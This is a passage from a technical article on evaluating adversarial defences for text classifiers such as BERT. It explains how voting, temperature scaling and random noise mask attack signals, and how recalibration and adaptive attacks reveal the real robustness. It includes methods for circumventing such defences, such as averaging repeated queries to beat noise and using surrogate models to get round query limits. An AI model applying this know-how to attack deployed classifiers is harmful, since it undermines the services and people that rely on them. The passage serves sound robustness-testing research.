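| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Clean accuracy was the same whether the defence averaged scores or counted votes. Suppose all 100 copies of a sports item give Sports a probability of about 0.95. One replacement lowers this to 0.75 in every copy, another lowers it to 0.70, and the two together lower it to 0.40. If the defence averages scores, the first replacement lowers the average, so TextFooler keeps it, adds the other and succeeds. If the defence counts votes, Sports still wins by 100 to 0 after either replacement alone, so TextFooler discards both and never tries them together, although the text with both would fool either version of the defence.

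The figures for RanMASK fit this explanation. With 5% of the words hidden, the copies are nearly identical and tend to vote the same way, and voting adds 47 points. With 90% hidden, the copies disagree more, so the vote shares still give the attack some information, and voting adds only 10 points. When RanMASK averages scores with 5% hidden, it is barely better than BERT with no defence, which kept 19.1%.

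Li and colleagues warn that comparing a voting defence with other defences may be unfair. Voting gives a score-based attack almost nothing but labels, which it was not designed to work from, while the other classifiers still return full scores. Li and colleagues also knew of no effective attack on voting ensembles. They expect voting to help in practice, but recommend averaging for anyone who wants to show that a defence works.

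Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, took a similar precaution when testing RSMI, a defence that adds noise inside the network and hides some of the most influential words. RSMI normally decides by vote, but they averaged scores in their tests to avoid giving a false impression of robustness. Under TextFooler, BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 56.4% with RSMI and 5.9% without it, and on AG News it was 63.2% with RSMI and 16.8% without it. The precaution may be incomplete, because they describe averaging only for the larger set of outputs that RSMI uses when a first vote among a few outputs is too close.

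### How temperature hides the signal

A single classifier can hide its signal in much the same way. Its last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With a temperature T, the probability of class c is

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T)

where l_c is the logit of class c and the sum covers all classes. T is normally 1. A lower temperature sharpens the output, so nearly all the probability goes to one class, and a higher one flattens it. Dividing every logit by the same number never changes which is largest, so the predicted label is the same at every temperature.

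The table uses an invented two-class model and a positive review. With two classes, only the gap between the logits matters, and the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T)). The table gives this probability to seven decimal places, roughly the precision at which programs usually store such numbers.

| Version of the review | Gap | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 0.9820138 | 1.0000000 | 1.0000000 |
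| Without "film" | 3.8 | 0.9781187 | 1.0000000 | 1.0000000 |
| Without "clever" | 2.5 | 0.9241418 | 1.0000000 | 1.0000000 |
| Without "superb" | 1.0 | 0.7310586 | 0.9999546 | 1.0000000 |
| "Superb" and "clever" replaced | −1.0 | 0.2689414 | 0.0000454 | 0.0000000 |

At the normal temperature, the attack ranks "superb" as the most important word and "clever" as the next. At 0.1, only "superb" stands out. At 0.01, every deletion has the same score, so the ranking is arbitrary, and any replacement that doesn't change the label by itself appears to have no effect. The model misclassifies the last version of the review at all three temperatures.

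In this two-class case, rounding hides the signal. Dividing by T keeps the gaps in order, so exact arithmetic would give TextFooler the same ranking at every temperature. With four classes, as on AG News, temperature can also reorder the words without any rounding, because at a low temperature the ranking depends almost entirely on the closest rival topic.

### A higher score from the same model

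*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, with one-sentence film reviews. Sharpening the outputs raised accuracy from 17.82% to 54.35% under TextFooler and from 20.11% to 65.60% under DeepWordBug, but only from 31.39% to 37.71% under BAE. It did not change the weights or predicted labels, so every rewording that fooled the original model would still have fooled the sharpened one.

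TextFooler's word rankings before and after sharpening had an average rank correlation of 0.29. With exact arithmetic, the correlation would have been 1. The attack therefore tried the words in a largely different order after sharpening.

Flattening the outputs had less effect against TextFooler, raising accuracy only to 20.98%. The flattened model's average confidence was 50.00007%. At the usual 32-bit precision, there are about a dozen distinct values between 50% and that average, so the attack may still have had a coarse signal to guide its search.

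A tester can remove the disguise by recalibrating the model, which means choosing a temperature at which its confidence roughly matches how often it is right. Raina and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They fitted a new temperature on a separate set of labelled texts, choosing the one that made the correct labels most probable.
2. They attacked the model with its logits divided by that temperature.
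3. They submitted the resulting texts to the original model and counted its errors.

Accuracy under TextFooler fell back to 17.82%, losing the entire gain. Accuracy under DeepWordBug fell to 21.64%, within two points of its starting value.

The same procedure failed on the flattened model. After recalibration, its accuracy under attack was 21.89% and its average confidence was still about 50%, so the fitting program had not found a suitable temperature. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature at which an attack did the most damage, which lowered accuracy to 17.82%. A tester should therefore look at the model's confidence after recalibrating, because the check hasn't worked if confidence is still extreme.

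The effect was larger on AG News, where they attacked 1,000 texts:

| DeBERTa on AG News | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outputs | 93.75% | 31.63% | 42.25% | 46.21% |
| Flattened outputs | 93.75% | 59.17% | 70.79% | 75.71% |
| Sharpened outputs | 93.75% | 84.79% | 88.21% | 88.17% |
| PGD training | 94.00% | 45.86% | 59.58% | 57.00% |
| DDi-AT training | 94.25% | 88.08% | 88.96% | 89.25% |

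A single division raised measured robust accuracy under TextFooler by 53 points, while PGD, which changes the training, raised it by 14. The comparison includes no recalibrated scores, but the sharpened and flattened models can be judged without them. They give the same labels as the ordinary model, so their true robust accuracy cannot exceed 31.63%. DDi-AT has different weights, so its 88.08% has to be checked separately.

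### Overconfidence by accident

DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training that Raina and colleagues adapted from work on images. Its models were almost always nearly 100% confident, although nobody designed the method to hide a signal. Raina and colleagues traced this confidence to gradient normalisation, which rescales every training update to the same length. Updates usually shrink as a model's errors shrink, so rescaling them probably keeps pushing the logits apart long after the model has learned the labels.

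To test this explanation, they added the same step to other training methods. The table shows the results on one-sentence reviews, including the average confidence on ordinary texts.

| Training | Average confidence | Accuracy under TextFooler | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08% | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.54% | 18.36% |
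| PGD | 97.56% | 19.92% | 19.90% |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 58.02% | 17.73% |
| ASCC, normalised gradients | 99.97% | 54.32% | 15.13% |

DDi-AT gained almost 39 points over ordinary training, but recalibration removed all but half a point of that gain. PGD without normalised gradients gained only two points, which it kept after recalibration. The difference in confidence may look small on ordinary texts (97% and 99.96%), but it was larger on texts that an attack had altered, where ordinary training averaged 86.04% without the normalisation and 99.93% with it.

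An uncorrected score can also lead researchers to choose the wrong settings. DDi-AT searches for damaging shifts in the word vectors during training, and Raina and colleagues varied the number of search steps:

| Search steps | Accuracy under PWWS | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.07% | 23.08% |
| 5 | 55.53% | 31.08% |
| 7 | 40.06% | 31.21% |

Tuning this method on the first column would have selected the least robust of the three models. The first-column scores for five and seven steps varied widely between training runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

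### Noise in the outputs

Random noise disrupts the search differently. The classifier's confidence still moves when the attacker changes a word, but the attacker can't tell how much of the movement comes from that change. AdvFooler, the defence introduced in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), adds fresh random noise to the network's internal vectors every time the network classifies a text. It needs no further training.

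They show what the noise does to TextFooler's importance score for a word. If the noise is small and has variance ν in each direction, the measured importance is approximately

I + e, where e is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance ν(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

I is the importance without noise. The vectors a and b measure how sensitive the output is to the internal vectors when the word is present and when it is deleted, respectively. The published theorem omits the squares, but they follow from its proof. In one AG News example, the most important word was "Airlines" without noise and "Yesterday" with noise.

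Hoang and colleagues used the limits from the 2021 benchmark, although their undefended BERT did much better on AG News than the 19.1% reported there. The table shows their results for BERT under TextFooler:

| Defence | AG News | Queries | IMDB | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 317 | 11.9% | 439 |
| SAFER | 46.7% | 333 | 50.5% | 1,262 |
| RanMASK | 54.6% | 512 | 35.8% | 2,392 |
| AdvFooler | 50.1% | 701 | 49.1% | 2,759 |

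AdvFooler came close to the best defence on each dataset and added little computing time. Classifying the IMDB test set took 77 seconds with it and 75 without, compared with about half an hour for SAFER or RanMASK. Adding noise also helped models that already had a defence. It raised the accuracy under attack of models trained with FreeLB from 49.9% to 63.2% on AG News and from 28.9% to 50.3% on IMDB.

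These tests used attacks that treat each answer as exact. An attacker who knows about the noise can submit the same text several times and average the answers. Suppose deleting one word truly lowers confidence by 0.10 and deleting another lowers it by 0.06, and each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. With one query for each deletion, the attack ranks the two words in the wrong order about 29% of the time. With 25 queries for each, the standard deviation of the averaged error falls to 0.01 and the order is wrong about 0.2% of the time. Ranking the words of a 44-word news item with 25 queries each would take 1,100 queries, half the 2021 benchmark's limit for an item of that length.

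Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such an attacker, and that averaging would recover importance scores close to the original ones. Their results therefore don't show how much of AdvFooler's gain would remain against one. The defence might keep some of that gain if the attacker ran out of queries, or if the noise also made the final predictions more stable.

Moon and colleagues tested a simpler defence that hides one random word in each copy of a text and averages over the copies. The attack succeeded 86.65% of the time with one copy and every time with 50. More copies make the output steadier, so a defence that improved the predictions should have become harder to attack. They concluded that most of the defence's protection had come from obstructing the attack.

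### When a slower search is a real gain

Defenders can reply that a service doesn't have to return its scores. If attackers see only labels, or if the service blocks them after a few hundred queries, a defence that slows the search protects real texts. AdvFooler raised TextFooler's average query count on IMDB from 439 to 2,759, which matters to anyone who pays per query. Moon and colleagues left voting out of their main comparison, but they also studied RSMI's voting version as a practical defence.

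The reply is sound for a stated kind of attacker, but it changes what the defence should be compared with. A provider can get much the same protection as voting or sharpened outputs by returning only the labels from an undefended model. SAFER's 78.6% should therefore be compared with the accuracy of an undefended BERT that hides its scores, which would also be well above 19.1% under TextFooler. Hiding scores does not stop an attacker who switches to a label-only attack, either, as the tests of LBA on undefended BERT showed.

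A limit on queries leaves a similar gap, because an attacker can search for adversarial examples on another model, with as many queries as needed, and send only the finished texts to the service.

### Checks that separate the two cases

Recalibration suits defences that don't change the predicted label, and it takes little compute. The tester needs the logits, or probabilities precise enough to recover the differences between them. Raina and colleagues recommend recalibration as a minimum for every robustness test. They also tried Platt scaling, a more flexible method, but it gave erratic results and sometimes weakened the attack, so a single temperature is safer.

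A label-only attack doesn't use confidence scores, so it works exactly as well against a model whose scores have been sharpened or flattened as against the original. It is less reliable against noise. When Hoang and colleagues ran such an attack on BERT, accuracy was 58.3% without AdvFooler and between 78.8% and 85.7% with it, depending on the amount of noise. As the attack restores the original words, noise can make it restore slightly too many and end on a text that the classifier usually classifies correctly. An attack that submitted each version several times would make this mistake less often, so the result doesn't show that AdvFooler removed the errors.

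A tester can create transferred examples by attacking one model and then submit them to the defended model, so the search needs no signal from the defended model. This test is most informative when the two models make nearly the same predictions, as the averaging and voting versions of SAFER do. When the models differ more, the failure of transferred examples is little evidence of robustness. Texts that fooled the ordinary film-review model under TextFooler left DDi-AT with 52.47% accuracy, only four points lower than under direct attack, while recalibration lowered DDi-AT's accuracy to 18.36%.

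To design an adaptive attack, the tester first works out how the defence changes the signal that guides the search. If the defence adds noise, the tester can average repeated answers and increase the number of repetitions until accuracy under attack stops falling. If it uses votes, the tester can attack the averaged scores and submit the resulting texts to the voting version. A text should count as robust only if all of these searches fail on it.

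Some gains do remain after such a check. Raina and colleagues propose a defence that trains the model at a temperature of 200, which forces it to push the logits further apart. The model would be extremely overconfident at the normal temperature, so they recalibrated it before reporting results. On one-sentence reviews, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.83%, compared with 18.79% for the same training at a temperature of 1, and clean accuracy fell by one point. Adding the higher temperature to ASCC raised accuracy from 15.13% to 27.36%. Wang and Lin found much larger gains, of more than 30 points, on three datasets with a training temperature of 10, but they mention only TextAttack's default settings and no recalibration.
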